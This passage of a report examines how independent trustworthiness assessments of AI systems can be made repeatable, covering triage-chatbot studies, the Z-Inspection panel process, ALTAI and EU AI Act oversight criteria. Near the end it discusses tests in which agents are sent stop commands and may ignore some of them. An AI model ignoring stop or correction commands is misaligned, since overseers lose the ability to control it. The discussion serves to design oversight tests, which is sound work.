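# Independent trustworthiness assessment of AI systems: keeping it repeatable across lifecycle stages and sectors

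## What an independent trustworthiness assessment is and what makes it repeatable

An independent trustworthiness assessment is an examination of an AI system by people who did not build it, do not operate it and have no stake in the result. The assessors examine whether the system is safe, fair, robust, transparent and properly overseen, and record a finding and the evidence for it on each point. Hospitals, public agencies and regulators can use these findings to decide whether to buy a system, permit it or keep it running. Different assessors should therefore reach the same findings about the same system, although this is difficult to achieve.

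### Two tests of AI triage

One example comes from medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for consumers. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 short patient cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and graded its advice on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The team concluded that AI triage for consumers poses safety risks.

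Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then tested six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases, using one variant of each. With the original wording, the models under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 48 responses (17%). A hospital considering such a tool would have two rather different verdicts to weigh.

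Differences in the systems and the evidence could explain the gap. The second team never tested ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. This may matter less than it seems, because in the first team's released data ChatGPT Health was correct on 80.0% of the same 60 cases in their basic variant, against 81.8% for the six models. As for the evidence, only four of the 60 cases are unambiguous emergencies, and the 52% is 33 wrong answers out of 64, from four cases in 16 variants each. The variants changed such things as the patient's race and gender or added an obstacle to getting care. On the four basic variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. Four answers are too few to be strong evidence, but they suggest that the headline figure depends a good deal on the choice of variants.

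The test itself can also affect the result. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the four emergencies as ordinary patient messages and let the models reply in prose, under-triage rose to 50%, compared with 21% when the same messages ended with a demand for a single letter. Two language models graded the prose answers. Every answer they counted as under-triage had told the patient to seek care the same day, which they placed in the "within 24–48 hours" category. The grade therefore depends on whether the criterion treats same-day care for a severe asthma attack as a failure, and on the grader's judgement of whether a given reply amounts to same-day care. The study cannot fully separate the two kinds of effect, since each format drew a fresh response from the model.

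Two other explanations do not obviously apply in this case but could often apply in others. An assessor may depend on the developer for money or access, and a developer may update the system between examinations.

### What trustworthiness covers

The standard definition of trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Verifiability includes both measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. By this definition, a triage tool that never misses an emergency is not trustworthy if nobody can show this.

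The definition does not specify the expectations. According to ISO/IEC, the relevant characteristics depend on the context or sector and on the product. The vocabulary gives fifteen examples, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. Fairness is not among them, perhaps because the document covers information technology in general. Several of the definitions also refer to conditions that the vocabulary leaves unspecified. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", and a robust one maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances". Two assessors who choose different conditions will examine different things under the same name. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition but arrives at eight dimensions, including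 fairness, human oversight, and efficiency in computing and energy.

A more settled list for AI is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an independent expert group that the Commission had set up the year before. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It rested the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system does and why it reached a decision. From these it derived seven requirements:

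- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions when they use the system, and somebody is in a position to supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands faults and attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the system owner, meaning the organisation that develops or deploys the system, protects personal data and controls the quality of the data and access to them.
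- Transparency: others can trace how the system reached a decision, the explanation suits the person who receives it, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and those it affects have a part in its development and use.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system is sustainable, and its owner has considered its effects on society and on other living beings.
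- Accountability: somebody answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people whom it wrongs can obtain redress.

The same group turned the requirements into questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* of 2020. The questions on oversight include whether the people who supervise the system have had specific training for it, and whether there is a "stop button". Organisations fill in the list themselves and may add or drop elements to suit their sector. The group's members state that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Outside assessors also use the requirements, including the expert panels of Z-Inspection, a process for examining AI systems in their setting.

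### Who assesses, and what they call it

A company that fills in ALTAI is judging its own work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls this a first-party activity, even if the company hires a consultant and controls what the consultant does. A second party has a user's interest in the system. A hospital that tests a triage tool before buying it is a second party, and so is a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third-party assessors more loosely, as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include another department of the same firm.

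Assessment is the broadest term for this work and covers any examination that ends in findings. Conformity assessment is narrower. ISO/IEC define it as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, meaning stated needs or expectations. Unstated expectations fall outside it, although they may matter a great deal to whether people can rely on a system. In the same vocabulary, an audit is a process of gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an object meets specified requirements. The requirements must exist before the audit begins, and may come from a regulation or a technical standard.

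Writers on AI do not keep to this usage. Kim and colleagues borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to establish what is wrong with it, while assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that others call all of this an audit. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) places audits both before and after deployment and distinguishes them by their independence, so a check by the product team itself might better be called "evaluation" or "assurance". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses assurance as the umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, whoever does it, and treats audit as one specialism within it. A report labelled "assurance" may therefore describe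 the developer's own check or a long examination by outsiders, and readers have to check who did the work and what it involved.

Certification has a more stable meaning. It is a statement that a third party issues after the examination, saying that the object fulfils the specified requirements. When a first party issues such a statement, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the ISO/IEC wording, adds that neither provides a legal guarantee by itself. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an assessment body is competent and impartial.

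### The five lifecycle stages

Assessors can assess a system at any stage of its life. During design, the system owner decides what the system is for, whom it will affect and what counts as acceptable performance. During development, engineers collect data, build the system and test it. During deployment, the system goes into use in a particular organisation, with real users. During monitoring, the owner watches how the system performs and responds to faults and to changes in the system or its surroundings. Decommissioning takes the system out of service and settles what happens to its data and the people who relied on it.

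An AI system's lifecycle stage limits what an assessor can examine. While a triage tool is being designed, the assessor can read the plans and question the people who wrote them, but has no error rate to measure yet.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

The vocabulary for agreement between results comes from metrology, the science of measurement. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes three sets of conditions. Under repeatability conditions, everything stays the same, including the procedure, operators, measuring system and place, and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the operators, places and measuring systems differ. Under intermediate conditions, the procedure and place stay the same over a long period, but other conditions, such as the operators, change.

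Applied to AI, repeatability is how closely an assessment's results agree when the same assessors apply the same procedure to the same system under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different assessors or laboratories examine the same system. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, advises stating which conditions changed and which did not. In the two triage studies, the system changed as well as the team, so they test whether a finding about one product holds for similar products, not whether the ChatGPT Health results are reproducible. Usage also varies here. Raza and colleagues use "reliability" for results that are stable across runs and raters, and "reproducibility" for assessments with enough records for outsiders to redo the work.

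A valid assessment measures the property it claims to measure, under the conditions that matter. Repeatable results don't establish validity. In a preliminary study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma emergency 25 times and required it to answer with a letter. The model chose too low a level of urgency all 25 times, so the result was repeatable. When given the same content and allowed to answer in prose, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Patients who consult a chatbot normally read prose, so the first result misrepresented the advice they would have read.

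The error can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose an assessor tests a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patient records that the developer set aside from its own data. If the program is deterministic, its score will be the same every time. But according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, tests on data from the same source almost always overstate how well a model performs elsewhere. The guide cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. When researchers tested it independently at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would give 0.5.

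### Why judging values differs from measuring length

Two assessors may disagree about whether a triage tool treats patients fairly without either having made an error. They may have read the same evidence with equal care but differ over how much extra waiting for everyone is acceptable to prevent one missed emergency. No shared standard settles that question. Measuring a table is different because the table has a definite length and everyone uses the same metre. If two people get different lengths, at least one has made an error, and a better instrument will bring their results closer together.

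In the triage study, a physician reviewed 15 answers on which the physician's own grade had differed from the reference standard or from both language-model graders. When asked what the model had literally recommended, the physician agreed with at least one grader in all 15 cases, but when asked what would have been appropriate, the physician's answer fell within the reference standard in only 6. The disagreement in these cases was more about what the model should have recommended than about what it had recommended. The review cannot show how common such disagreement is, because it involved one physician and a sample chosen for its difficulty.

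Metrologists disagree about whether their definitions should extend beyond quantities to nominal properties, which sort things into kinds without ranking them, as blood groups do. When JCGM (2021) asked its member organisations about this during work on a new edition of the vocabulary, the answers were "sometimes strong" on both sides, and the committee left the definitions unchanged, with notes recording the debate. A finding of "fair" or "unfair" is even less like a length measurement than a blood group is, because laboratories at least agree on what makes blood type A.

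There are also practical obstacles to repeating an assessment. Assessors remember their first verdict, which may influence their second. The provider of an online model may also change it between assessments, so the second assessment would examine a different system.

A judgement can be open to checking even where there is no true value to compare it with, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows for inspection against general requirements "on the basis of professional judgement". It is reasonable to expect assessors to follow the same written procedure each time, in enough detail for another team to apply it. They should record their reasons so that a reader can trace a finding back to the evidence and see where a value judgement came in. Several assessors should also judge the same material separately and publish how far they differ, for instance with kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for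 chance. A finding on fairness would then have a known spread, much as a careful length measurement has a margin of error.

Can assessments meet these demands at each stage of a system's life, including stages with little to test? And does a framework developed in one sector, such as healthcare, still work in another with different standards, such as environmental monitoring?

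## Assessment by an expert panel: the Z-Inspection process

Z-Inspection is a process in which a panel of experts from several fields examines an AI system together with its owner and then advises the owner on what to change. It began as a university project in which a team of computer scientists tried to assess a real system against the European guidelines. They could judge its technical properties, but not how well it suited its field or what ethical problems it raised, so they brought in people who could. In *Z-Inspection®*, Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) described the result as, to their knowledge, the first process for assessing trustworthy AI in practice.

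The fullest account of how Z-Inspection works comes from its developers and early users. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) reviews five cases. Four were in healthcare: a system that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, a tool that recognises cardiac arrest in emergency calls, a tool that helps dermatologists understand an AI's predictions about skin lesions, and a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients. The fifth concerned monitoring heather fields from satellite images.

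The process has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve, and the panel keeps a log throughout. The cardiac arrest case shows most clearly what happens in each phase.

### The cardiac arrest tool

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem the tool was meant to solve. The trained dispatchers who answer medical emergency calls to 112 in Copenhagen, such as nurses and paramedics, were missing about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions, and every minute without them lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. But each of the 65 or so dispatchers hears only 10 to 20 such calls a year.

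A start-up built the tool for researchers at the city's emergency service. It transcribes the call and looks for patterns of question and answer that suggest cardiac arrest. If it finds one, it shows an alert to the dispatcher, who may act on it or ignore it.

The emergency service's researchers first applied the tool to recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The tool took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, against 54 for the dispatchers, but only 20.9% of its alarms were correct, against 33.0% of theirs. The researchers then ran a randomised trial on 5,242 calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues reported the results in January 2021 in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The tool recognised more arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly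 more than those who did not. By the time these results came out, the tool had been in routine use for some months.

### Set-up

The panel and the system owner begin with the preconditions. They establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether any important stakeholders are missing, and whether a panel will return later, perhaps with different members. They also agree on how to handle trade secrets, which can involve non-disclosure agreements and limits on what the panel may publish.

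The experts must have no conflict of interest. If an outside company built the system, Vetter and colleagues keep that company off the panel and ask the system's owner to declare that it has no compromising ties to the company. In some cases they also let the owner handle all communication with the company. They adopted these rules after assessing a system that was already on sale.

In Copenhagen, the panel had no direct contact with the start-up and signed no non-disclosure agreement. This protected the panel's independence but considerably limited what it could test, because the details of the model stayed secret and the panel could not rebuild it to measure its performance. The panel could only analyse an anonymised dataset from the trial, which included recognition times and whether each suspected arrest was real. Zicari and colleagues reproduced the trial's findings from this dataset.

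Vetter and colleagues divide the panel into eight roles:

- a team lead, who coordinates the work and the reports
- a rapporteur, who takes minutes and organises the documents
- domain experts, who know the problem that the system is supposed to solve
- legal experts, who look for liability, privacy and discrimination problems
- technical experts in machine learning and data science
- representatives of the end users
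- representatives of the people whom the system affects, such as patients
- ethicists or philosophers, who help the others to recognise ethical problems

They found that teams of 10 to 20 worked best. Smaller teams tend to lack some of the necessary expertise, and larger ones lose time to communication. They also advise against adding members late, which can upset the balance of views, unless the panel turns out to lack knowledge it needs. Their example team has 15 members, with two seats for the system owner and none for affected people, although a few pages later they assign affected people their own working group. A new team that copied the example would therefore leave out one of the eight roles. The Copenhagen panel, which predates this advice, had about 30 participants in its main phase.

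In the last step of set-up, the panel sets the boundaries of the assessment by deciding which parts of the system to examine and how much of its surroundings to include. It also states what it will leave out. Zicari and colleagues considered everyone from callers and paramedics to the public health system, but did not assess whether the tool complied with the law. Anyone repeating an assessment would need these boundaries in writing, since a panel that set wider ones would probably find more issues.

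### Assess

The panel starts by writing socio-technical scenarios, which describe the system in use, including its purpose, the people involved, their expectations and the setting. The owner presents the system in a series of workshops and answers the panel's questions. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how people would use a system, even when they had little experience of the system's wider effects. They therefore keep the owner's information separate from the panel's and ask the owner for verifiable claims, meaning precise statements about what the system can do, with evidence for each. They use Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a framework common in aviation and the nuclear industry, to break broad claims into smaller, checkable ones.

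Evidence does not always settle disagreements between experts. During the work on the skin-lesion tool, experts on the panel took opposing positions that Vetter and colleagues regarded as equally valid. The panel discussed both positions openly, and the owner then refined the tool's main goal.

In Copenhagen, the earlier study had suggested that the tool would help dispatchers, but the trial found no such benefit. The panel proposed several explanations. Dispatchers might not trust the alerts, or might be tired of false ones, since fewer than one in five was correct. The alert might also fail to convey urgency, perhaps because the dispatchers had helped to design it. Zicari and colleagues did not test these explanations and left the verification of claims to a later paper, so the issues they report are preliminary.

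After the scenarios, the panel splits into working groups. In early assessments, a single mixed team described the issues, but Vetter and colleagues later preferred groups whose members share a background, such as radiologists or machine-learning experts. Each group writes a first report independently, which speeds up the work and makes it harder for one person to sway everyone. The groups then comment on one another's reports and revise their own.

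Many panel members have no training in ethics. To help them, the panel uses a catalogue of eight common tensions between values, which the Nuffield Foundation published in 2019:

- accuracy and fairness
- accuracy and explainability
- privacy and transparency
- quality of services and privacy
- personalisation and solidarity
- convenience and dignity
- efficiency and safety or sustainability
- satisfying preferences and equality

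Members can also describe a tension in their own words if none of these fits. The panel then sorts the tensions by consensus into true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas, which call for different kinds of recommendation in the resolve phase.

After writing in free text, the groups map each issue to the European guidelines by identifying the parts it conflicts with. Vetter and colleagues found the four principles too coarse for this and the sub-requirements too numerous, so they settled on the seven requirements. (The original process had two more, on respect for the values of Western democracy and on avoiding concentrations of power.) Finally, a group of "mappers" with members from every working group merges overlapping issues into one list that they all agree on.

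The Copenhagen panel formed four groups, on ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning. The groups reached agreement in different ways. In one, two volunteers led four participants through two or three calls. According to Zicari and colleagues, the hard part was to stop looking for issues, which might have continued indefinitely without a short form that each participant had to fill in. They concede that the form left out some ethical nuance. The four groups' results were then merged into ten issues at a workshop.

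| Issue | What the panel recorded | Where the panel mapped it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting an alert | It is unclear whether the tool advises dispatchers or controls them | Human agency and oversight |
| Personal data | It is unclear how well the service protects callers' identities and who can see them | Privacy and data governance |
| Consent | Only the dispatchers gave written consent to the trial | "Fundamental rights" |
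| Training data | The data probably contain too few languages, accents and voice patterns | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Harm from errors | False alarms may send ambulances away from other patients | Technical robustness and safety |
| No explanations | Dispatchers cannot see why an alert appears | Transparency |
| Cybersecurity | The model may be open to attack | Technical robustness and safety |
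| Usefulness | The tool did not significantly improve recognition | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Design of the trials | The patients and dispatchers were not a diverse group | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Legal status | It is unclear whether the tool is a medical device and whether the authorities assessed its safety properly | Technical robustness and safety |

The list would be useful to an owner, but the mapping is uneven. "Fundamental rights" is not one of the seven requirements, and nothing appears under accountability, although the panel had discussed at some length who would be liable if a dispatcher ignored a correct alert. According to the entry on accepting or rejecting alerts, dispatchers were not involved in designing the system, but the scenario describes workshops in which they helped to design the alert. Both could be true if dispatchers helped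 to design only the alert. The panel's explanations for the disappointing trial depend partly on how far dispatchers were involved in the design, which a reader cannot determine from the report.

### Resolve

The panel now makes recommendations to the owner. Its advice on a tension between values depends on how it classified the tension in the assess phase. A true dilemma is a tension that any AI system for the same problem would face. The panel advises the owner to acknowledge the dilemma, choose a trade-off and explain the choice publicly. A dilemma in practice comes from the features of the particular system, and the advice is usually technical, such as collecting more data, validating the model further or giving users a better way to report problems. In a false dilemma, an option exists that satisfies both values, and the panel recommends it. Where necessary, the phase also includes plans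 for monitoring the system over time.

Zicari and colleagues list nine tensions in the Copenhagen case. They classify eight as true dilemmas, one as a dilemma in practice (whose autonomy and consent count in the trial), and none as a false dilemma. Some of these labels are open to question. One of the true dilemmas is between fairness and accuracy, because the tool is accurate on average but may discriminate against minorities due to bias in its training data. But the panel also recommended better training data, the kind of advice Vetter and colleagues later attached to dilemmas in practice, so another panel could reasonably have used that label. The choice matters because an owner with a true dilemma mainly has to explain a trade-off, while an owner with a dilemma in practice has a problem to fix.

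The panel made five preliminary recommendations:

- Help dispatchers to understand the predictions, for instance by showing which words contributed most to an alert.
- Train the tool on data that represent the population better, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on it.
- Involve potential patients and callers in the redesign.
- Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the tool's accuracy.
- Ask the Danish authorities whether the tool needs certification as a medical device.

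The last of these was the most pressing, at least legally. The owner had told the panel that the tool had no such certificate, and Zicari and colleagues expected new EU rules to require one from May 2021.

### Fifty issues and a clustering tool

The consolidation step was much harder in the COVID-19 case. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) describes the assessment of a system that uses chest X-rays to estimate how badly COVID-19 has damaged different regions of a patient's lungs. A radiology department in Brescia, Italy, had been using it experimentally since December 2020, so the panel was assessing a system already in use.

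Over 40 experts worked in parallel groups and identified over 50 issues. According to Vetter and colleagues, people can merge a list by hand when it has fewer than about ten entries. With over 50, no one could keep all the issues in mind, and the experts had nothing to discuss without a first draft. The mappers tried to divide the list by sorting the issues under the seven requirements, but this failed because the groups had assigned similar issues to "vastly different" requirements.

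Part of the trouble was that doctors, ethicists and computer scientists described similar problems in the terms of their own fields, and often from different angles. One issue was that users could not easily trace how the system got from an image to a score. The final mapping put this under three requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency. All three are defensible, because a radiologist who cannot follow the score is in a poor position to overrule it, an engineer cannot easily tell when the system is failing, and a patient cannot get an explanation.

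Vetter and colleagues then built a language-processing tool that compared the issue descriptions and grouped those with similar meanings. The mappers discussed the groups and agreed on a final list. The grouping was "not perfect", but it made the task far easier. Vetter and colleagues have used the tool in only one case and still regard human consensus as essential.

The tool successfully grouped the issues by their descriptions, after sorting them by requirement had failed. This suggests that the groups agreed more about what was wrong with the system than about which requirement it violated. That conclusion is only tentative, because the people who built the tool also judged how well it worked. A fixed program should also produce the same clusters from the same texts, which makes the process slightly more repeatable, but a new panel would write different texts.

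### Is the variety a strength?

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping of an issue "strongly depends on the background of the person performing the mapping". They consider this an advantage, because people from different fields bring out different sides of a problem.

This seems right for finding problems. They observed that clinicians who treat different populations had different concerns about equity, and that a general physician and a dermatologist may want different things from an AI tool. A panel of similar people would probably agree more often, but they might well miss the same problems, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the findings were valid.

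The argument is weaker for the mapping, which classifies problems that the panel has already found. Suppose a hospital has a system assessed twice, a year apart, and the number of fairness issues doubles. The hospital cannot tell whether the system became less fair or the second panel included more people who tend to see problems in terms of fairness. Consensus makes this harder, because the final list includes only the agreed mapping and not how far the groups differed beforehand.

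The panel could measure this variety and still keep it. The groups already work independently, but each maps the issues it found itself, so their mappings cannot be compared one by one. If every group also mapped a common list before the consensus discussion, the panel could publish an agreement statistic such as kappa alongside the result. This would take some volunteer time, though probably little compared with the rest of the process.

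A harder problem is whether a new panel could follow the same procedure. Vetter and colleagues describe Z-Inspection as the least rigid of the six assessment frameworks they compare. It has no explicit list of common pitfalls or required evidence, and panels need people who already know the process. They defend this flexibility because it lets a panel adapt to the system it is assessing. But two panels could follow the process faithfully and still ask for different evidence. In none of the five cases did a second panel independently assess the same system, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how much the findings would differ.

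How much this matters depends on how the findings will be used. Vetter and colleagues compare the panel's role to scientific peer review, in which outside experts give non-binding advice. An author can benefit from two reviewers who raise different objections, and so can the owner of an AI system. A regulator deciding whether to permit the system needs an answer that depends much less on who was on the panel. Z-Inspection's developers do not offer the process for that purpose. The initiative is not a certifying body, and they describe its assessments as a complement to legal and technical audits.

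### Self-assessment or independent assessment?

Vetter and colleagues state that they conducted all five assessments "as self-assessments together with the stakeholders owning the use-cases". Later in the article, they write that the process has been used for "multiple independent third-party assessments". Each description is partly accurate.

The term "self-assessment" accurately describes the owner's role. The owner asks for the assessment, supplies most of the information, may sit on the panel and decides what to do with the advice. In the Copenhagen case, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg led the team that worked with the start-up on the tool, was first author of the trial and co-wrote the assessment. This overlap calls for some caution, although the assessment openly reports the trial's disappointing result.

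The outside experts are independent. They have passed a conflict-of-interest check, neither they nor the initiative takes money from the owner, and the vendor is not on the panel. This provides much more separation than when a company fills in a checklist about its own product.

The outside experts may meet the ISO/IEC definition of a third party, but a panel that includes the owner's staff does not. Zicari and colleagues use the most accurate wording, describing their case as a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the owner. A buyer who reads "independent third-party assessment" might reasonably assume that the owner did not contribute to the findings.

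### Limits that the developers admit

The process depends on the owner's good faith, because owners can withhold information that might lead to a bad result and can ignore the recommendations. Zicari and colleagues expect organisations that volunteer for an assessment to be open to change. If so, the cases so far come from unusually willing owners and provide little evidence of how the process would work with a reluctant one.

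The experts are unpaid, some taking part as researchers and others in their spare time. Vetter and colleagues report that contributions varied in quality and quantity. Too few qualified people were available for code reviews, security reviews or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The cybersecurity entry for Copenhagen therefore records a possible weakness that nobody had tested. Owners should not take such a short entry as evidence that the system is secure.

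Vetter and colleagues also accept that many steps are subjective, especially mapping and consolidation, and that a panel may wrongly dismiss information because of its own biases or gaps in knowledge. Earlier panels, for example, lacked expertise in human behaviour and human-machine interaction. This was a serious omission in the Copenhagen case, where the main puzzle was why dispatchers did not benefit from the alerts.

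### Later work on the method

Several publications from 2024 to 2026 describe, apply or recommend the process, and most do little beyond that. The overview *Auditing of AI* (2024) presents it as one of several auditing procedures in a field that still lacks established standards. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025), whose authors include some of the method's developers, argues that it can prepare organisations for the EU's AI law. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports its use in designing a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores. The OECD's catalogue of tools includes a *Z-Inspection®* entry, which carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse what it lists.

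Happonen's (2026) master's thesis, *Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Innovation*, makes the stronger claim that Z-Inspection brings "measurable improvements" over traditional assessment methods. The evidence is a Nordic project that built models to predict whether headache treatment would fail, using data on 106 Danish and 454 Norwegian patients. The assessors identified some useful problems to fix, including an over-representation of women in the data, incomplete plans for audit trails and a lack of stress tests. But the findings include no measured comparison with another method, and Happonen worked on the project. The "interviews" in a separate part of the thesis, on project management, are answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The thesis shows that a panel can find problems in a system under development, but it provides little evidence on whether a panel does so better or more consistently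 than other methods.

Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an article on a European Commission portal, is more cautious. It draws on interviews with the method's founder and two Dutch officials, so it is not an outside evaluation either, but it acknowledges that the results may depend on who is on the panel and that the process is hard to scale to large numbers of systems. The initiative addresses the dependence on the panel through broader participation. This should reduce the risk of missing an issue, but it may make the process harder to scale, since the panel with over 40 experts struggled most to consolidate its findings.

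## Turning principles into criteria that can be checked

The experts in the COVID-19 case found many problems with the lung-scoring system, but they filed similar problems under very different requirements. A requirement such as "human agency and oversight" is so broad that assessors have to agree on narrower criteria before they can judge a system against it. A criterion is a statement specific enough for an assessor to decide from evidence whether the system meets it. Turning a principle into a criterion takes several steps, and someone has to make a choice at each one.

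### Human oversight, step by step

The EU's AI Act makes the principle that people should stay in control of an AI system a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

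Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so an assessor cannot rely on the easiest check, which is to confirm that a person approves every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight.

The next step is to turn the requirement into questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) does this for hiring systems. Some of its questions have factual answers, such as who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it happens. Others still require judgment, such as whether the overseers are "adequately trained".

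Someone then has to decide what evidence would answer the question. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides checks into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven checks on robustness and safety are tests, but all seven on human agency and oversight are controls, including the check that an operator can take over at any time. An assessor could therefore accept a written procedure for taking over without trying it.

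Another of the seven checks is whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically satisfy a record-keeping duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. For example, a log might show that a nurse clicked "confirm" but not what the nurse could see or change at that moment.

Raza and colleagues propose tests for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. The assessor sends stop commands and corrections while the agent is working, then converts the percentage that take effect into a score from 0 to 4. If the agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight score cannot exceed 1.

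These rules are easy to repeat, but the thresholds look too generous. Any success rate of 80% or more earns a 4 ("excellent"), so an agent that ignored one stop command in five would get the top score on that test. Raza and colleagues describe the thresholds as defaults and leave calibrating them to future work. The tolerable number of failures will also depend on the sector.

The last step is a pass condition. Here is how the whole chain might look for a hypothetical tool that ranks patients in an emergency department:

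| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | People stay in control of the system |
| Requirement | A nurse can override the tool's urgency level |
| Question | When a nurse changes the level, does the queue follow the nurse? |
| Evidence | Records of 200 overrides that the assessor enters in a copy of the live system |
| Scoring rule | The share of overrides that take effect within five seconds |
| Pass condition | All 200 |

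Two assessors who followed this table would probably agree. But even 200 successes out of 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, if the trials are independent.

More importantly, the criterion covers only one of the five abilities in Article 14. The override could work every time, and the nurses might still never use it. To check for automation bias, an assessor could insert wrong urgency levels into simulated shifts and count how many the nurses correct. That would take far more work than testing a button, and the result would depend on which nurses took part.

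### ALTAI

The EU's self-assessment list contains questions but no criteria for judging the answers. In the section on oversight, the organisation first classifies its system. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. "Human-in-command" means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when to use it. The organisation then answers four questions, which cover training, a stop button, ways to detect and respond to harmful effects, and special measures for self-learning or autonomous systems.

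ALTAI does not specify what evidence should support an answer, how to score it or what would count as a pass. An organisation could answer "yes" to the training question after a one-hour video or a month-long course. *E-LENS* (2025) objects that most of the questions are simple yes/no checks and that the list lacks actionable recommendations. Some questions are also too abstract to settle. One is whether the system could interfere with users' decisions "in any other unintended and undesirable way", which no organisation could gather enough evidence to rule out.

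Other questions do not fit every system or every respondent. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system called SMIRK. Most of the list was applicable, but the parts on wider social and environmental issues were too broad for a supplier of such systems. The supplier also could not answer some questions alone. For instance, preventing drivers from relying too much on automation depends on the carmaker and the suppliers of the car's other assistance systems. The study recommended versions of the list for different sectors and lifecycle stages.

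Nobody outside an organisation has to check its answers to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's questions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports criticism of this and of the lack of any assessment criterion. Two companies with identical systems could give opposite answers, and no step in the process would reveal it. The group designed the questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection" within an organisation, and they may well do that, but they are a poor basis for comparing systems.

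Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to reduce the subjectivity by calculating scores. They treat ALTAI's requirements and the system's components as points in a network, with links showing which depend on which. They then apply PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, and a variant called TrustRank. In TrustRank, people first choose some "seed" points that they trust. Each point's score combines its seed value with a share of the scores of the points that link to it:

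score = (1 − α) × seed value + α × (sum of each linking point's score ÷ its number of outgoing links)

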